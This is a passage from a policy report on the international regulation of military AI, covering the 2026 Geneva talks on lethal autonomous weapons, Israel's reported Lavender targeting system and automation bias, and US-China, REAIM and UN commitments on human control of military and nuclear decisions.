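| **No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself** | France listed it as missing |

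Some of these cuts are less certain than others. Human Rights Watch says the final report covers only humanitarian law, while Brazil and the chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is a little wider. On the last evening, Türkiye's delegate was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters, so delegates either deleted it that night or kept a weaker version than France wanted.

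The group also dropped requirements that LAWS be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable from the report. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability. The December text does not use these words, though the July draft did. The group added and removed them within nine months.

The chair said he deleted the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He left the matter for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

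Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that Washington wanted flexibility, including on human judgement. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March the US delegation had refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". By September delegates were calling the requirement "control and human judgment". That wording keeps "control" but doesn't require it to be human, which is probably why the order was reversed. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which could include choosing a weapon's settings long before it attacks.

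On 3 September Switzerland said the draft was already the minimum it needed, and Brazil said any further dilution would be "untenable". Delegates diluted it further over the next day and a half, but both countries still joined the consensus. Austria explained a week later that it had accepted the result, which was well below its expectations, because it offered a basis for negotiating a treaty. Deciding by consensus favoured the states that could most easily do without a text.

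### No provision for verification

The December text has no provisions for verification. Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, tests them and investigates its own incidents. States may exchange information about their legal reviews, but may withhold whatever they consider a security or commercial secret. No state has to declare its LAWS, report an attack to anyone abroad or admit inspectors.

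The final report does not appear to have added any checks between states. The chair's summary to the preparatory meeting covered every main part of the report and mentioned none. In the transcript of that meeting, France's delegate credits the report with "verification measures", but the delegate may have meant measures on human control. The transcript is an automatic record of an interpreter's words, the French word *contrôle* can mean either control or verification, and the phrase comes at the point in the list where the measures on human control belong.

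Some of the cuts would also make it harder to add checks later. One removed requirement was traceability, which means that somebody can reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a target. It was the requirement closest to the sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann propose. With no ban on manufacture or stockpiling, a state could build and store LAWS that fail the legal test without breaching the text until it launched one, so an inspector who found them in storage would have no violation to report.

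States have kept the ban on blinding lasers without inspections, but doctors can recognise a laser injury to the eye. Autonomous and remotely controlled drones leave the same wounds, so a rival would often not know that anyone had broken the rule on autonomous weapons, and could not retaliate in kind.

The United States has suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to LAWS. India made a similar proposal. Such exchanges might show which armies set limits on time and area. Because each state would decide what to reveal, the exchanges would expose few secrets, but they would not catch a state that was lying.

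### Who wants a treaty

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil read out the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) for 42 states, which declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. The signatories included Austria, France, Germany and Pakistan. By the end of the March 2026 session more than 70 states had taken this position, and by September there were 76, including a majority (70) of the convention's 128 parties.

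Austria argues that the technology is spreading too fast for more discussion, and that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle any of the remaining disputes. Brazil wants a binding protocol and called a simple extension of the talks unacceptable. Bangladesh's delegate made a less idealistic argument in the September debate, saying that states limit a weapon when they are safer without it and that delay allows military realities to overtake the agreements already reached.

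Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It holds that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI, and that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts the need for human control, but thinks each state should decide what form it takes. It also wants the Geneva group to remain a place for discussion.

The US position is less absolute. It praised the characterisation and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings and specialist subgroups. But Reuters reported that the United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and slow technical work suits a government that wants to avoid a treaty. It may also be right that the details need the time, since the group had failed to agree even on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

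China said much less. Its delegate welcomed the report, supported the development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. He or she did not say whether the rules should be binding, so China could side with either camp later.

A treaty without the main producers might achieve little, and even some governments that like the idea of binding rules worry about this. Singapore's delegate said a binding agreement would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. The same objection applies to the ban on cluster munitions, but lethal autonomous weapons are a harder case because a cluster bomb leaves recognisable debris, so outsiders can at least condemn its use.

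### The November review conference

In October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution on the subject. It received 163 votes in favour, according to Anews, compared with 156 for the previous year's resolution (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The earlier text, which became the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote is not binding, and at least 35 of the 163 supporters are not parties to the CCW.

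The CCW's parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their five-yearly review conference. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked them for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

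The talks lasted until the early morning of 21 November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Guardian reporting, states that Russia drew them out to prevent tighter restrictions. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television, reports that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The conference president and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both used "elaborate".

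The new mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the decision itself restricts nothing. Still, the mandate goes further than the previous one, which was to list elements of a possible instrument.

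Reactions differed mainly over whether that was worth another two years of talks. Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that armies were already using autonomous weapons while governments talked.

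Consensus still applies, so the states that weakened the September report can do the same to the instrument and have a say in whether it will be binding. The General Assembly could avoid this by putting a treaty to a vote, and October's vote suggests that one would pass. But many governments want to keep the issue in the CCW. Russia calls other forums counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September that parallel talks would deepen the divisions. The military powers at least take part in the Geneva talks, and nobody could make them join talks elsewhere.

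## Lavender and other systems that recommend targets

The new Geneva mandate concerns weapons that attack without human involvement. Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to select people to kill, only produced names, which officers then approved. Like Maven, it is a decision-support system, and some of its users have said they spent little time on each target. If a ban on autonomous weapons cannot cover Lavender, it will exclude nearly all targeting software.

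### What journalists and the army say

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from one article, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and did not want to be named. The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call ran the article on 3 April 2024 and shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024).

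Abraham's article begins with a 2021 book that an Israeli general wrote under a pen name. The general, who by 2024 commanded the intelligence unit 8200, wanted a machine that could generate thousands of targets in wartime, because people found and approved them too slowly. The table describes three systems that do parts of this job. It draws on Abraham's article, The Conversation, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

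| System | What it takes in | What it puts out | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lavender** | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents, such as their phone contacts | A score for how likely each person is to belong to an armed group, and a list of suspects | Officers approve names |
| **The Gospel** (Habsora in Hebrew) | Intelligence that the army has not described in detail | Buildings and other sites to bomb | Officers approve sites |
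| **Where's Daddy?** | The location of a listed person's mobile phone | An alert when the person reaches a chosen place, often the family home | Officers order the strike |

Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, according to Abraham. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen somebody or looking at the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes a passage in which one officer describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The armed groups were thought to have no women fighters, so a woman on the list was presumed to be a mistake.

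On a list of about 37,000 names, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistaken names. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through the list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. A hundred officers could have spent an hour on every name in a little over nine working weeks. If the account is right, the army had the time to review each name properly but chose to move faster.

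Less is known about the Gospel. The Conversation repeats +972's report that the system generates targets "almost automatically", and quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory".

The Israeli military denies most of this. It told the journalists that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who must check independently that each target meets the legal definition. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack.

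Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also write, in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post article from December 2024, they say that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required. This is partly consistent with Abraham's account, in which commanders also decided how certain a name had to be. The 20 seconds are best read as one officer's description of his or her own habits. Records of when each officer opened and approved a name would settle how long the decisions took, but only the Israeli military could have them.

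### Whether the ban would apply

The Geneva group's final report changed the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system again. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted version. It defines such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The wording on loss of life is close to what South Korea had wanted.

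On a plain reading, the definition excludes Lavender. An officer approves the name, a pilot usually releases the bomb, and Lavender is not connected to any weapon. SIPRI reached the same conclusion about decision-support systems under an earlier draft. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by how they cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter attacks the farmer, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms the farmer only if a person believes the software and acts on it.

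The case for including Lavender is that an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that the target is a man has almost no part in choosing the target. On this view, Lavender chooses the person, Where's Daddy? finds the moment and a guided bomb carries out the strike, so the software and the weapon are one system.

The text gives little support to the argument about seconds, because it sets no minimum for what the person has to do. Even the crude check on Lavender's names could change the outcome, because an officer who found a woman on the list would reject her.

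The argument that such a program and a weapon form one system is stronger. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean components that the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that the new wording, "operating together", means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. It could also describe a loose network in which a sensor feeds an analysis program, the program's output goes to a weapon, and these roles change from one attack to the next. A program that compiles target lists could be part of such a network.

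But if the system runs from Lavender to the aircraft, its operators include the officer who approves the name and the pilot who drops the bomb, and both intervene. The wide reading therefore fails as long as a person has to act at some point in the chain.

This changes if the aircraft has no pilot. Suppose a force sends the approved names to an armed drone that tracks the listed people by their phones and attacks them by itself. If officers have to approve each name but an administrator can switch that step off, the combined system is capable of attacking without their approval. On the chair's reading, it would then be a lethal autonomous weapon system even while officers went on approving every name. Blanchard and Bruun make a similar point about the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has an "auto-fire" mode as well as a manual mode where an operator decides to fire. They conclude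 that any line between the two kinds of system may have to depend on how a force uses them.

The drone could also fall outside the definition under the exception for a "specific group of targets", which applies only if people determined the group themselves. If officers approve thousands of names at 20 seconds each, it is debatable whether they or the software determined the group. The quality of the review would therefore matter legally for the drone, though not for Lavender itself. A government would have a strong incentive to say that a quick approval was enough.

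### How people treat a machine's advice

The value of quick approval depends on how people respond to advice from software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

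Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Some heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still going on. The advice was right or wrong at random.

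The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate the bias. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy trials in which an AI would be expected to give advice, so it appears to include the half in which the advice was right. The paper's statistical model uses only the trials with wrong advice and predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

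The cadets did fairly well, which is evidence against the idea that people simply accept a recommendation they are shown, but the result may have little bearing on Lavender. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and everything they needed was in the picture. Lavender's reviewers reportedly started from the machine's answer and did not have to look at the evidence. Twenty seconds is also too short to assess a man's phone records and contacts, though ten can be enough to compare a wing with a diagram.

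The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested (8.5%, against 4.6%). That is sensible, but it means that a good reputation reduces checking. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who hear that a system is right nine times in ten may therefore be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

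Distrust can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The experiment is less informative about distrust. Both groups appear to have rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

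Kahn and colleagues add that automation bias is not the only danger. Standing orders can also tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, and then the fault lies with senior commanders. Abraham's account of Lavender describes something close to this, and training individual officers would not fix that problem.

In its December 2025 text, the GGE on LAWS asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but only for autonomous weapons. The text does not apply to people who approve a program's recommendations, though they are probably the most exposed to the bias.

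### Six uses under the final wording

The table applies the September definition, with the chair's explanations, to six military uses of software.

| Use | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Ship-defence gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles** | Covered | It selects and attacks targets by itself. Its defensive purpose makes no difference, and it could also shoot down an aircraft with a crew. |
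| **Loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target** | Disputed | It is covered if it can choose among all the radars in an area, and excluded if it can only hit what its operator has picked. States disagree about cases in between, such as a column of tanks that the crew picked hours earlier. |
| **Target list with human approval, such as Lavender** | Excluded | A person approves each name and somebody else launches the weapon. |
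| **Planning assistant, such as a chatbot that suggests which bomb to use** | Excluded | It advises staff and has no connection to a weapon. |
| **Early-warning classifier, which decides whether a radar signal is a missile** | Disputed | By itself it attacks nothing. If it feeds the ship's gun, the two may be "operating together". |
| **Cyber tool that finds and disables enemy computers by itself** | Disputed | It is unclear whether a program is a weapon under this convention. It would also have to be capable of killing, for instance by cutting the power to a hospital. |

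The definition covers a navy's automatic guns, but the navy could keep them if it met the requirements on judgement and control. Still, the definition does not match the danger to civilians very closely, since it covers a gun that shoots at missiles over the sea and excludes a list of tens of thousands of people recommended as targets.

American policy makes some of the same distinctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes some "fire-and-forget" missiles and closely resembles the Geneva exception, so a loitering munition that attacks a chosen column would probably qualify under both. The directive that sets these definitions, which CNAS (2023) published with commentary, also covers non-lethal force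 but not cyber capabilities.

Sari worries about the early-warning classifier. Because the definition depends on capability, a sensor or analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could supply data to one. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality under its Article 36, and might have to review such programs too. It is unclear whether the delegates intended this. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, says it will conduct reviews only according to its own obligations.

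### Three ways to close the gap

States could widen the definition to cover software that recommends targets. SIPRI notes that some people think the Geneva group could already discuss such software, because its mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons. A wider definition would be hard to limit, though. Maven has more than 100,000 users, many of whom do not work on targets, and a planning assistant can influence an attack without naming a target.

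Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by AWS* that the definition of an autonomous weapon should depend more on how the operator and the system divide the work. The quality of the human review would then affect whether a system meets the definition. Lavender might count as autonomous with a 20-second check but not with an hour's review. But a system could then change category from one shift to the next without anyone outside the force noticing. Under the capability test, a state cannot exempt a weapon by promising to use it carefully.

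A rule on human control of all uses of force would leave the definition unchanged. It could bar attacks on a target until a person has examined the evidence for it. The rule would apply equally to Lavender, Maven, a remotely controlled drone and a list that analysts had typed by hand. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Sari breaks that duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on the target, and confirming that the person or object is the intended target. The reported check on Lavender's names tested reliability only weakly and did almost nothing to meet the other three requirements.

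The ICRC's proposals do not go as far. Its proposed ban on LAWS that target people would outlaw the drone that hunts listed people by their phones, but not the use of Lavender with piloted aircraft, because the ban too would apply only to LAWS.

Of the three options, a rule on human control fits the problem best, because it governs what the officer does rather than what the software is. Detecting a breach would be as hard as with Maven. The claims about Lavender became public because officers talked to a journalist, and a rival cannot count on such disclosures. A force could seal its approval records, as Gubrud and Altmann propose for drones, but inspectors who opened them would see which phones and people the force was watching.

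The remaining possibility is a separate instrument on decision support. Blanchard and Bruun list it as one of three approaches, along with adding these systems to the existing talks and making no special arrangements for them. They think the similarities and differences between decision support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed. A separate instrument could deal with questions that matter more for software than for weapons, such as how many wrong names a force may tolerate and how it must test for them. The Geneva group would also not have to reopen a definition that took three years to agree. The drawback is that the new process would start slowly, as the talks on autonomous weapons did.

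### Whether a wider scope would drive away the major powers

One objection to all three options is that the states with the most advanced systems would refuse them. The United States and Russia already oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. Washington has just used Maven in a war and seems unlikely to accept limits on software that its forces use every day. Under the consensus rule, one refusal could also block the narrower agreement on autonomous weapons. On this view, states should accept whatever limits on those weapons they can agree on now and leave decision support for later.

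Campaigners answer that a weak agreement can be worse than a strong one that some states don't join. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, points to the treaties on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, whose supporters chose a strong text over universal agreement. Varella was writing about the definition of autonomous weapons, but the argument applies equally to decision support. In the same debate, Austria warned that a poor definition adopted only to reach consensus could damage the discussions for "decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) mentions that states unable to get a negotiating mandate by consensus could make a formal proposal under the convention itself.

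The precedents for a ban are not very reassuring. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a strike that began with Lavender, unlike one with cluster bombs, leaves no debris that shows what was used.

If an agreement covers only weapons that act without a person, the easiest way for a state to comply is to have an officer approve targets from a list that software produces. The agreement would then push member states' armies towards systems like Lavender, in which software largely chooses the targets but a person is responsible.

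The major powers might also find a rule on human control easier to accept than the objection assumes. The head of US Central Command has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and the Israeli military says that its analysts check every target independently. A rule could require both militaries to do what they say. But if it required only a human decision, an officer could comply by spending 20 seconds on each target, so it would also have to specify what evidence the officer must examine. Governments would probably resist that requirement, as the United States resisted the words "human control" in Geneva.

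## Political commitments on military AI and nuclear decisions

The United States accepted the words "human control" for nuclear weapons 16 months before its delegation refused them for autonomous weapons in Geneva. On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, a public promise that creates no legal duty.

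The agreement between Biden and Xi not to give AI control over nuclear weapons was the first such statement by the two countries, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in a briefing archived by The American Presidency Project. The countries' first official talks on AI, in May 2024, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions, and separate talks on nuclear arms had stalled. Sullivan did not think either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He called human control "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

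### What the nuclear statement leaves out

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a chain of steps, and AI could play a part in all of them. France and the United Kingdom promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", a wider formula than the Lima one. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both formulas. The table applies them to an invented missile alert.

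| Step | What software might do | Lima statement | French-British formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Judge whether a satellite has seen missiles launch | Not covered | Covered |
| **Assessment** | Combine radar and satellite data to estimate how many missiles are coming, and where they will land | Not covered | Covered |
| **Advice** | Rank the possible responses for the president | Not covered | Covered |
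| **Decision** | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Covered |
| **Launch** | Transmit the order to the missile crews | Unclear | Covered |

A president could therefore keep full control of the decision, as the Lima statement requires, and still order a strike because of a false alarm. The wider formula would not keep AI out of the warning system either, because it only requires that people stay involved. That involvement can be as brief as the 20-second checks reportedly made on Lavender's names.

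The United States had used nearly the same words as France and Britain in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the Lima statement was narrower than US policy. Two months before Lima, China did not endorse a summit document in Seoul that contained the wider wording. China gave no detailed reason, but it may have been willing to accept only the narrower version.

The omission will probably matter more with time. Asia Financial cites a Pentagon estimate that China had 500 operational warheads in 2023 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030, with many of its weapons at higher readiness. A government can launch readier missiles sooner after a warning, which makes fast software more useful.

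### An unverifiable promise that may still hold

Neither government offered the other a way to check the Lima statement. Doing so would require examining the software and procedures of nuclear command. No state will show these to a rival, because a rival who knew how a warning reaches the president could block or fake one. Outside observation would not help, since a missile launch looks the same whether a person or a program ordered it.

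Nuclear command is also becoming harder to separate from other military software. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon has a strategy to connect the networks of all its forces and use AI to interpret the data, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. An inspector who wanted to see only the nuclear systems might have to look at much of the other military software too.

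The promise could still hold under Coe and Vaynman's model. In their inequality, G is what a state gains by cheating and τ is the probability of detection. A leader who let a program launch nuclear weapons would risk losing the country to a software fault, so G is probably negative for most leaders. If so, the promise holds even if τ is zero.

The exception is a leader who expects to die in a surprise attack before giving any order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system, for that situation in the 1980s, although it reportedly kept a few officers in the launch process. A government with the same fear today would have a reason to break the Lima statement, and nobody would know if it did.

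For AI in warning and advice, G is clearly positive, because a few extra minutes matter a great deal to a president. The statement therefore rules out automated launches, which neither side much wanted, but allows AI in warning and advice, which both have reason to use. It may still be useful as a first step, as Sullivan argued, and officials in either country can cite it against a proposal to automate launches. It does much less to reassure a rival who already suspects such a project.

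### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments returned to the subject at a Washington summit in September 2026, where President Donald Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump made clear that this would not include much openness, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

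On 19 November 2026 the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had proposed working together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

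Bessent described it in two ways. The wider version requires people to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the narrower one says "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Because Trump ordered the war on Iran, the narrower version would have allowed software to choose and attack all 1,000 targets on the first day by itself. The wider version would have required a person to take part in every strike, and it would stop any force from letting an autonomous weapon attack alone. The United States was opposing binding rules on such weapons in Geneva that same week, so it probably means the narrower version.

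TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has said what counts as a major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machine recommendations unless states define which decisions must stay with people. He added that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

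Some of that work could happen unofficially. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Anything more formal looks distant. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

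### The Political Declaration

The United States had earlier tried to set rules for military AI. In February 2023 the State Department published the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and it issued a revised version that November. The declaration covers all military AI, from weapons and decision-support systems to payroll software.

Governments that endorse the declaration promise ten measures. These include reviewing the legality of their systems, having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, training staff to recognise automation bias, giving each system a defined purpose and testing it throughout its life. Governments should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Their own defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built it, but other states have no right to see the results.

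The February version also contained the wider nuclear commitment, which covered "informing and executing" decisions. The State Department dropped it in the revision, so the final text contains no specific commitment on nuclear weapons.

CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called the first version of the US declaration on military AI a good but unilateral step and urged the United States to bring in its closest allies. The United States did so, and by the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, though Russia and China had not. They probably had little reason to adopt a text that was written in Washington and gave them no information about what American forces were doing.

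The United States was still recruiting supporters for the declaration in 2024, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The declaration has no treaty body to sustain it, so its influence depends heavily on its sponsor. Since Trump returned to office, the United States has voted against a UN resolution on military AI, stayed away from the UN talks that followed and refused to sign a much shorter list of principles at an international summit.

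### The REAIM summits

That summit was the third on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at the first meeting. About the same number, but not China, endorsed a more detailed *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 participating countries signed, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian report that draws on Reuters.

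The A Coruña principles asked little of signatories, who would hold people responsible for AI-driven weapons, keep chains of command clear and share information about their oversight where possible. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Officials said states face a dilemma, because one that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that do not. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies also made governments hesitate.

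REAIM covers AI in internal systems as well as weapons, but its participants have struggled to be specific. At the Seoul summit they agreed that the debate had been too general and abstract, according to the Carnegie Council (2024), and James Black of RAND Europe said they were still in the "problem-finding, not problem-solving, phase". The Dutch foreign ministry also set up an expert commission through REAIM, GC REAIM, which published its guidance as *Responsible by Design* (2025). The ideas have become more detailed, but fewer governments are willing to sign.

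### The UN resolutions

The most lasting product of REAIM may be a UN General Assembly resolution, first introduced by the Netherlands and South Korea in 2024. The Dutch government's *Verenigde Naties (VN) nemen Nederlandse AI-resolutie aan* (2024) traces it to the call to action from The Hague. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and called for voluntary help to developing countries. The Assembly's First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

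In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a follow-up to the 2024 resolution by 167 votes to 5 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The follow-up's main practical result was three days of informal talks. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against the follow-up, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The U.S. delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

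The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. They were the first UN meeting on military AI in general, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Delegates discussed Maven and similar systems directly. Possible responses ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected anything binding. The participants largely agreed only that they should talk again. UN members approved the resolution for a third year that autumn, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Korean Culture and Information Service, 2026).

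In 2025 Mexico proposed a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In it the General Assembly "demands" human control over all these systems, which is much wider than the Lima statement. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put such control into practice and, if they wish, to inform others about them. However, General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

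The nuclear resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, France and Britain all voted against it, although the text cites the American commitment at Lima and the French-British formula with approval. They may have objected to the rest of the text, which begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, also describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. At a meeting in early December 2026, 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons separately called for human control of these weapons. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

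### Promises for software, perhaps law for weapons

| Commitment | Does it reach software outside a weapon? | Legal force | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lima statement, 2024** | Only for the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| **Shenzhen understanding, 2026** | Perhaps, for "major" operations | None | None |
| **Political Declaration, 2023** | Yes | None | None |
| **REAIM principles, 2026** | Yes | None | None |
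| **UN resolutions, 2024 to 2026** | Yes | None | None, though states may report voluntarily |
| **Geneva instrument on autonomous weapons** | Mostly not | Undecided | None so far |

Every commitment that clearly covers internal computer systems is voluntary, and the only commitment that may become binding is mainly about weapons. Of the binding laws on civilian AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention excludes national defence, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Humanitarian law binds an officer who approves a target from a list as much as it binds a pilot, but it has no rules written for software.

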